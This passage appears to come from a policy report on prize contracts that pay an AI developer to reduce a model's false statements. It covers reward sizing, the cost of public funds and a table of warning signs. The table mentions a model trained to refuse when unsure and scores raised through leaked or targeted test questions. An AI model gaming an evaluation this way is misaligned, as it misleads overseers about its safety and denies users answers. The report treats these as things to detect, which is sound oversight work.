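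Before signing, the agency should run the developer's last few models on the hidden test to see how fast their errors are falling. If false statements look likely to halve even without the safety work, a harder target will usually work better than a larger reward. Suppose the chance of a halving without the work has risen to 0.4. Requiring a three-quarters cut instead might lower the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.1 without the work, and from 0.6 to 0.45 with it. If the work still costs $80 million, the harder target gives the public a safer model and lowers the minimum reward from $438 million to $223 million and the expected payment from $232 million to $92 million.

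#### The cost of public money

The cost of public money can change which reward the agency should choose, though not the developer's minimum reward. CPB reports that US federal guidance adds 25 per cent to the cost of public spending. For transport projects, Denmark and Slovenia add 20 per cent and Sweden adds 30, while most European countries add nothing. Bastani notes in *The Marginal Cost of Public Funds* that scholars disagree on both the definition and the size of this cost.

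When the developer's cost is uncertain and success is worth $1 billion, $187.5 million remains the best reward if the agency adds 20, 25 or 30 per cent. If it adds less than about 12 per cent, the best reward is $375 million, but the choice between the two makes little difference to the expected net gain. With nothing added, the expected net gain is $201 million for the larger reward and $187 million for the smaller one.

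### Warning signs

Some mistakes will become visible only after the agency announces the contract. If the developer doesn't register and the contract requires no deposit, the developer is more likely to be objecting to other terms, such as giving inspectors access to its models, than to the size of the reward, because signing puts none of its money at risk. If the contract does require a deposit, the reward may be too small, but an agency that offers $187.5 million has already accepted a one-in-three chance that the work will cost too much.

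Rising scores are harder to interpret, so the agency needs a comparison that the developer can't train for. Artificial Analysis keeps some of its questions private. Across 86 models, scores on its public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991, and the average gap was 0.2 points on a scale from −100 to 100. If a developer's score rises by several points on the contract's questions but not on new questions of equal difficulty, the cause is more likely to be leaked questions or narrow training than a safer model.

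The same signs can help a funder judge contracts for other milestones. A sign may have more than one cause, so the last column suggests where to look first.

| Warning sign | Likely causes | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody registers | The reward is below the developers' minimum; the deposit is too large; inspection terms are too intrusive; developers doubt that the funder will pay | Ask developers which term they object to, then have independent engineers estimate the cost again |
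| A developer reaches the milestone within weeks | Ordinary progress was faster than expected; the developer had already finished the work; someone leaked the questions | Run the developer's earlier models on the test and look at when the work began |
| Refusals rise | The gate is too loose or covers too few everyday tasks; the developer has trained the model to decline when unsure | Count correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately |
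| Scores rise while independent tests don't | Leaked questions; training aimed at the test; a test that covers too little | Give old and new models fresh questions of equal difficulty |
| Errors return after payment | A later update put other goals first; the contract certified a version that customers no longer use | Retest the version now in use before paying the rest of the reward |
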